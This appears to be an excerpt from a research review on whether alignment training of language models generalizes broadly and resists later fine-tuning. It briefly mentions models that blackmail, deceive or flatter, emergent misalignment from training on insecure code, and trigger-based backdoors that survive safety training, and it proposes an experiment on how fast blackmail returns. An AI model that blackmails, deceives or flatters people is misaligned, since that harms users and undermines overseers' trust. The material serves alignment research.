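Kutasov and colleagues' results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, since both teams trained models on documents about AIs behaving well. But Kutasov and colleagues' documents described one character and the principles behind its choices, whereas OpenAI's described many fictional AIs choosing between two actions. Kutasov and colleagues also followed this with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior, and the models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and working code. Early gains in alignment should survive more easily when later training also rewards aligned behavior.

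### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months after that work, a member of the same company's interpretability team gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey has access to Anthropic's models, but this is an overall judgment rather than the result of one experiment. The success of the advice data is compatible with it, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach generalized badly and had to try many datasets to find one that did better.

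*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more favorable results. AI agents devised post-training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each problem already had a public benchmark, so the new tests measured failures the agents knew they were meant to fix. They did not test for behavior that nobody thought to specify, which is what Lindsey's concern covers.

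Results can also depend on the model. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction brings broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The trained model was also harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. They got much weaker results on two other models, possibly because those models had less room to improve or needed better data.

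These studies measure how broad alignment is, and in one case how well it resists hostile prompts. Broad alignment is not necessarily durable, even though a model that understands why it should refuse seems to have more to unlearn. Emergent misalignment is broad, yet Huang and colleagues removed most of it with a few steps of training on good advice, while backdoors tied to a single trigger can survive extensive safety training.

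A behavior that generalizes broadly might even be easier to remove. If one general disposition controls how a model acts in many situations, changing that disposition changes the model's behavior in all of them. Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to do this. A model that had learned many separate rules would behave badly in situations the rules missed, but an attacker might have to remove the rules one by one.

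Anthropic's experimental models would be good for testing this. The model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies and the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice blackmail at about the same low rate. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same harmless data and, in a separate run, on the same harmful data, then record how quickly blackmail returns in each. If it returns more slowly in the model trained on advice, the training that makes alignment broader also makes it more durable. If it returns more slowly in the model trained on near-copies, developers may have to choose between breadth and durability or use both kinds of training.
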